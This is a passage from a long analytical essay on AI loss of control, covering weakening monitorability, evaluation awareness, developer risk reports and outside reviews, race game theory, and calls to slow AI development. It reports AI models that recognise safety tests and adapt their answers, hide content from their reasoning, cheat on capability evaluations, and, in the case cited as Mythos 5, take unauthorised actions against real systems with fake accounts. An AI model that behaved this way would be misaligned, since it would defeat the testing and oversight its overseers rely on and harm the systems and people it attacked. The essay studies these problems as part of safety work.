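Government testers have seen the same decline. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report on how people audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The report, which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that the conditions this work depends on were likely to deteriorate unless developers acted. AISI has since tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

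In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* ("Has AI learned mental arithmetic, and can it evade monitoring?"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

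These figures are estimates of difficulty, not of the time the model took. They matter because reading the chain of thought works best when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning. Skill at solving equations may not carry over to planning a deception. Still, models can clearly do more thinking than before without leaving a written record.

AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do on request, and according to 凤凰网, AISI gave no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

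AISI still finds monitoring valuable, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In its simulations, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to make the chain of thought more reliable again, or combine it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internals. But he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

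### Tests that a model can recognise

Behavioural tests don't require anyone to understand what happens inside a model. Testers give the model a job in a made-up setting and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't, then see what it does. For example, they might ask the accounts agent to hide a loss at a fictional company. If it refuses in hundreds of varied cases, testers have some reason to expect it to refuse in real ones.

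This reasoning assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but many models can now tell the difference. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in the made-up data can reveal that a scenario is a test.

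Some simple statistics show how much this could matter. If a model fails a test with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large *n*,

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of those trials, and its behaviour in them isn't a reliable guide to how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Testers can then use only the other 40 trials, from which they can conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 7%.

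This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. A model can think it might be in a test without being sure, and it can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, just as a driver who notices a police car may already have been keeping to the speed limit. Cheema calls such consistent behaviour *evaluation invariance*, and Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it. If developers could show that a model had this property, the 96% figure would hardly matter.

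Developers would need to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Researchers could, for example, weaken the internal pattern that represents being tested and see whether the model misbehaves more. Outsiders who see only a model's answers can't do this, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues for giving evaluators access to the internals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already tells developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly, and to leave a safety margin for what the tests might have missed.

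Suspecting a test may not always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked real systems in the summer while stating that it was in a simulation. If a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real, tests could make it look worse than it is, and the danger in use would come from real situations that it mistakes for tests.

The same uncertainty makes signs of improvement hard to interpret. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI test, both Anthropic and AISI found that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Companies also report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes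 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Even when a test correctly finds a flaw, developers may not foresee its consequences. Anthropic partly blames its summer incidents on weaknesses it had described in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model, but it still didn't predict the break-ins.

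### Why METR rated the risk as low

Outside reviewers have agreed that the risk is low, even if developers can't explain their models and have doubts about their tests. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined its case on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

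Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

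Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. It supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. The report concludes that each line of evidence makes such unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

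But some of these lines of evidence could fail together. What Anthropic knows about its earlier models presumably also comes largely from tests and monitoring. If models can recognise tests, this could weaken both that evidence and the current test results. Anthropic lists test awareness among the limits of its case, saying it may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

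Limited capability is a reassuring reason because it holds whatever a model's tendencies are. A system that can't defeat a company's security won't cause a catastrophe by doing so, however badly aligned it is. For the same reason, the reassurance disappears as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

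1% × 30% × 50% = 0.15%

If a later model is 90% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 13.5%. Alignment and safeguards are no worse than before, but the developer now depends on them, and METR found them the least convincing parts of the case.

It is also getting harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but it didn't have enough hard tasks to do so. METR still judged, based on several kinds of evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

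Tests can also overstate ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that passes a hard task may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Pachocki says it is getting harder to know exactly how capable AI is.

This uncertainty affects decisions about release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. The blogger Mowshowitz, who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks these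 decisions are usually good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low, but he wants Anthropic to say in advance what result would change its mind.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has risen over the past year. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's models as of that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as low and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The company deserves credit for revising the rating, although real incidents rather than its own tests prompted the change.

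### When testing can replace explanation

People safely use many things they only partly understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and nobody can yet fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Engineers can't calculate every eddy of air around a wing, so they put models in wind tunnels and fly prototypes. If regulators had insisted on a full explanation first, patients would have gone without good medicines for decades. It would be unreasonable to demand one for every use of AI.

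There is also evidence that alignment is improving, including OpenAI's assessment of Astra and the better behaviour of newer Claude models when Anthropic re-created one of its incidents. But in simulations that AISI described in late September, Astra took unauthorised attack actions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be true, since a model described as "better aligned" overall may behave better in most situations and worse in a few.

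AI may also help to solve the problem. Pachocki expects that developing a theory of generalization will require such help, and notes that progress in AI has produced alignment methods before. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when models began to reason in writing. AI systems could run many more interpretability experiments than people can, but someone has to check their work, and checking has become difficult. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that developers used two models from early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex, to debug and assist with the models' own evaluations, which could let a misaligned model sabotage them. AI help is safest where people can check a result without trusting the system that produced it.

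The comparison with drugs and aircraft is most useful for showing what makes testing work. For tests to stand in for an explanation of an AI system, five things would have to be true:

1. The tests resemble the situations the system will meet in use, including unfamiliar ones.
2. The system behaves the same way whether or not it appears to be in a test.
3. Testers run enough trials to rule out any failure rate that would matter, given how bad a failure would be.
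4. The results still apply after the developer changes the system, or the developer tests it again.
5. When the system fails in use, people notice in time and can repair the damage.

Drug trials come close to meeting all five. A pill can't detect that it is being tested, and the factory keeps making the same molecule after the trial. If a rare side effect appears later, it harms some patients, but doctors report it and the regulator can withdraw the drug. Many uses of AI are similar. A company that uses AI to sort customer complaints doesn't need to know how the network works if it tests the system on thousands of real complaints and has staff check a sample every week.

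For loss of control, nearly all of these conditions are in doubt. Models recognise when they are being tested, and nobody has shown how much this changes their behaviour. New models soon replace the tested ones and end up in situations that no test covered. People would also have no clear way to repair the damage.

Even in aviation, the number of trials needed makes it impractical to prove safety by testing alone. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which usually means a chance of about one in a billion for each hour of flight. By the rule above, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, then calculate the risk for the whole aircraft from their knowledge of how the parts work and how they could fail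 together.

AI developers can't yet do this, because they have no comparable account of a model's parts. They can often predict everyday behaviour well enough from tests, so the claim that they don't understand their systems is too strong for such behaviour. The claim is well supported for rare failures with irreversible consequences, where people most need an explanation and testing helps least. Developers might still gain that understanding if they had enough time before models became capable of causing such failures. Cotra argues that to get there, companies and outside investigators need to produce and publish far more evidence about how models behave and how well safeguards work, so that other scientists can check it.

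## How competition affects safety

More time would help developers understand their systems, but a company that slows down may lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't. This competitive disadvantage is the second premise of the argument about control. The pressure to hurry depends on what a company gains by finishing first, what it would lose in a disaster, and how much its own haste adds to the danger.

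### A game for two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each must choose whether to be careful or to rush. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each firm loses 100. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of winning the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50% each | 5% |
| One rushes | 80% for the firm that rushes, 20% for the careful one | 20% |
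| Both rush | 50% each | 25% |

A firm that rushes against a careful rival can expect

(0.8 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 44

The first bracket is the chance of no disaster times the chance of winning times the prize, and the second is the expected loss from a disaster. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table, with firm A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
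|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 42.5, 42.5 | −4, 44 |
| **A rushes** | 44, −4 | 12.5, 12.5 |

If B is careful, A gets 44 by rushing and 42.5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 12.5 by rushing and −4 by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both rush. They get 12.5 each, when they could have had 42.5 each by both being careful, and the risk of disaster is five times as high. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither firm has made a mistake about the odds, and a promise to be careful wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

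Most of the pressure to rush here comes from the fear of being the only careful firm, and greed plays a small part. Rushing is worth 1.5 more than care when the rival is careful, but 16.5 more when the rival rushes.

Now let a disaster cost each firm 200 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 37.5, 37.5 | −24, 24 |
| **A rushes** | 24, −24 | −12.5, −12.5 |

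Each firm now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to rush if its rival rushes, so both could end up careful or both could end up rushing. The problem is now whether each firm trusts the other to be careful. Firm A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that B will be. If the loss from a disaster were 120, that threshold would be 91%. An inspector who could show each firm what the other was doing would solve this problem, whereas in the original game somebody would also have to punish cheating.

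In this game, a firm's best choice depends on the size of the loss from a disaster. If the loss is below 110, a firm does best by rushing, whatever its rival does. Between 110 and 430, it does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Above 430, it does best by taking care, even if its rival rushes.

Firms act on the risk they believe in, so even the cost of an AI takeover may not make them careful. That cost could be far above 430 for every real company, since its executives would lose everything along with everyone else. Suppose a disaster costs 200, and one firm thinks that rushing alone carries a 10% risk, not 20%. It expects 52 from rushing against a careful rival, so it rushes. Its rival believes the original numbers and would have preferred to be careful, but once it sees the first firm rushing, it does better to rush as well. The most optimistic firm can therefore lead all the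 others to rush, and estimates of AI risk vary enormously. In a disaster short of extinction, a company can also lose only what it owns, while the harm to strangers could be far greater.

### When firms can respond to each other

Real firms face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the original game again for each new generation of models, and each stays careful only as long as the other does. A firm that rushes gains 1.5 in that round and then loses 30 in every later one, so even a fairly impatient firm would stay careful. The threat of retaliation fails if one firm can win the race for good in a single round, which some people expect recursive self-improvement to allow.

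In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race in which two AI firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The race is safe as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the AI could cause a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far ahead the AI gets. Let *λ* be the rate at which disasters then occur, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can keep to a safe pace together only if

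*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms would gain by racing. Restraint is therefore stable only if the danger is at least as large as the growth they give up. Racing also remains stable until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Above that threshold, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Both fall as safety research speeds up, because firms then give up less by waiting for it. So better safety research makes restraint more attractive as well as making the systems safer.

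Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that a company uses internally before it releases them. Rivals can't respond to progress they can't see, so a firm that breaks an understanding could build a lead in secret. If the danger is moderate, restraint survives only when the delay between internal use and release is short enough, but if the danger is very high, restraint survives however long the delay, because cheating isn't worth it even when rivals can't see it. These results may be slightly too pessimistic, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their lost profits.

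### More rivals and more hostility

In an older model, openness can make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

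Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

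Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of ruining its own success. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

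or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers *s* because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to pay for its own recklessness.

The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *μ* = 2. This value means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
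|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These results are useful for the pattern they show, not as estimates for real AI, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e*. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so the leader takes fewer precautions when its nearest rival is closer.

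Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take chances with safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a larger field. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that it helps. Both can be right because their models differ. In the first, teams choose once, so they can respond to a close rival only by hurrying more. In the second, a firm can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the prospect of this restrains both. Publishing everyone's progress is therefore likely to be most useful when the companies already have an agreement to enforce.

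### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly.

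Past a critical number of firms, they go on racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. This sounds irrational, but a small example with invented numbers shows how it happens. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs everyone 200, and is otherwise worth 100 to whoever builds it. The winner can expect

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) = −20

A firm with no competitors would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still bears the risk and has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −80. The firm would rather win the race, with an expected payoff of −20. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms hit by the catastrophe either way "may as well participate". This could explain how some executives can sincerely warn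 about AI while spending billions to build it.

The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more money or chips always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, since firms use some of the resources for safety, but when there are more, it makes AGI less safe. A government that restricts computing power in a market with few competitors could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise, in some circumstances, in having fewer firms, a cautious public project, or binding commitments. If one firm can convince its competitors that it will put more into safety, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear.

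That last result is the opposite of what happens in the game with a disaster cost of 100, where rivals would exploit a firm that committed itself to care. So we can't tell from theory alone whether restraint by one company will spread. A remedy that reduces the number of competitors is also uncomfortable, because the companies already in front would welcome it. Two AI companies might race less than a larger group, but they would have a great deal of power over everyone else, and none of these models includes that harm.

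### What the employees asked for

Employees of the companies describe much the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, their letter of 28 July 2026. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

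Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after the letter was published, and the total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed its request. Mowshowitz also cites a rough tally from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Senior researchers were more likely to sign. Most employees did not sign, so the letter is better evidence of what prominent insiders think than of opinion across the industry.

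The companies' endorsement of a request for future tools is also fairly weak evidence that they would slow down if others did, because a firm that meant to rush could endorse it without giving anything up. Accepting inspectors now, before rivals do, would reveal more about a firm's intentions.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the label. In the two-firm game, raising the loss from a disaster from 100 to 120 is enough to change whether the label applies, so it would be unwise to base much on it. The practical difference is whether companies need reassurance or enforcement. The signatories asked for both technical tools and governance, which would presumably provide some reassurance and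 some enforcement.

Companies also face a legal obstacle to reassuring each other. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too mild. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, someone would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger but defends its vagueness, which allowed people to sign despite disagreeing about how soon a slowdown will be necessary. The bridge comparison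 also leaves out the problem the letter is about, which is that no company or country can stop AI development everywhere the way a city can close its own bridge.

### Rivalry with China

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Amodei writes in his second essay on pacing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead allows a team to be careful. On Amodei's figures, American companies that slowed down together would have at most about a year before China caught up.

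In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That is about as long as America's lead over China, or longer, so his plan seems to need either Chinese restraint or a bigger lead. He proposes to pursue both, through safety talks and continued American export controls. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers a personal reading that the lead may already be growing, because American companies have made it harder for Chinese ones to train on their models' outputs.

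In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, not a year or two. No plausible American lead is that long, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

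This is a sensible way to find out whether the two countries are in a game of trust or a prisoner's dilemma, but the test would use up part of the lead. Hostility also makes it harder. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and many in Washington agree. If each government thinks the other's victory would be about as bad as a disaster, *e* is close to 1, and both will accept a lot of risk to avoid losing. Their fear may be justified, but it raises the chance of an accident that neither government wants.

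In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Since then, according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help after an incident, but it wouldn't let either side check how fast the other was developing AI.

### Anthropic's six weeks

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic’s next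 model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

This shows that competition does not make every slowdown impossible. OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, but only after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic acted without such an emergency, though its own agents had caused trouble earlier in the year.

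The AI Futures Project calculated that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, and a run that starts later can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime.

The estimate comes from a model of AI development with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days is unreliable. It also doesn't measure what Anthropic said it wanted. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from stealing the weights even if the next dangerous capability arrives almost on schedule, but the delay would do very little to slow the whole field.

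Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By these estimates, the waiting period would slow progress several times as much as the delayed run, though it is the less conspicuous promise.

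Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful of the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After seeing the details, he thinks slowing down to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

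Some readers suspected that the delay wasn't real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and was going to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Outsiders can't settle this from a blog post, and neither could a competitor deciding whether to slow down too.

### The race to the top

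In Amodei's theory, one company's caution can spread through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and the market pushes others to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

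He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects mainly to this speed-up. He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces its competitors both to race and to improve their safety, which is a bad trade if the best safety practice is still far from good enough.

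There is some evidence that safety practices spread. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and it has since begun working with them. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, later recommended similar steps for the industry. But the accord came from a government, so it doesn't show that market pressure spread the practice. Amodei's account of recruitment doesn't show this either, because it is his own and he names no practice that a competitor adopted.

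Karpf doubts that the evaluators will do much to restrain the companies, even if every company admits them. In banking, he points out, supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the bank faces large fines. He argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of what its employees earn will eventually want a job there, while evaluators whom the company pays well will depend on it for their income. He compares the evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at their client Enron.

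His broader complaint is that all of Amodei's proposals help Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but noted in September that it had not been strong enough to delay the sale of shares. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed such decisions closely, thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so goes against its own interests.

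Bueno de Mesquita points out that regulation AI firms ask for can serve their interests and still be good, since a rule that binds every firm frees each one from the pressure to cut corners. That is a good reason to judge a rule by its effects, but it doesn't address Karpf's worry about who gets to write it.

Competition can reward safety work that customers value, since they don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job. Mowshowitz thinks the companies would sell more if they moved resources into alignment, even if this slowed progress slightly, and that they are neglecting their own interests by not doing so. Competition gives much less reward for reducing a small chance of a catastrophe, because everyone shares the benefit while one company pays for the delay. Practices that lose a company money are therefore the better test of Amodei's theory, which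 will look a good deal stronger if Anthropic's competitors also postpone training runs without an accident or a law to force them.

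## Whether progress is too fast for oversight

If every developer postponed a training run as Anthropic did, researchers and governments would gain some time to catch up. How much time they need depends on how fast AI advances compared with their ability to check it. The third premise of the argument about control is that AI capabilities grow faster than oversight can adapt.

### Four speeds

"AI is moving too fast" can mean that the best models are improving quickly or that people are coming to rely on them quickly. Safety research and law also move at their own speeds. The claim is about the gaps between these speeds, so it can't be judged from evidence about only one of them.

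Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is four years away, a reliable way to detect misaligned models is six years away, and a law that lets a regulator hold back a dangerous model is three years away. Now suppose that AI makes all research three times as fast but doesn't speed up legislation.

| | Time needed at the old pace | Time needed when research triples in speed |
|---|---|---|
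| Dangerous capability | 4 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Way to detect misalignment | 6 years | 2 years |
| Law | 3 years | 3 years |

Faster research can narrow one gap in oversight while opening another. The law arrives a year before the danger at the old pace but 20 months after it at the new pace, even though the legislators work just as fast as before. The detection method is late at either pace, but the delay shrinks from two years to eight months.

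The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. That is not unusually slow for a law, but ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

### Measuring capability

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI helping to build its successors. Three measures are relevant to this claim, and each tracks something different.

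The best known is the *time horizon* that METR calculates. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form,

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in far less time, and nobody has shown that it can run safely alone for eight hours.

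Such an agent may not be able to do a professional's daily work either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the times were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and that the tasks had clear goals a computer could check. Agents do worse on messier work.

Recent models have become too capable for METR to measure their time horizons reliably. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But METR had so few long tasks that that model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its estimates above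 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, but more recently they have doubled closer to every four.

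If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles steadily, its ability does not necessarily grow steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

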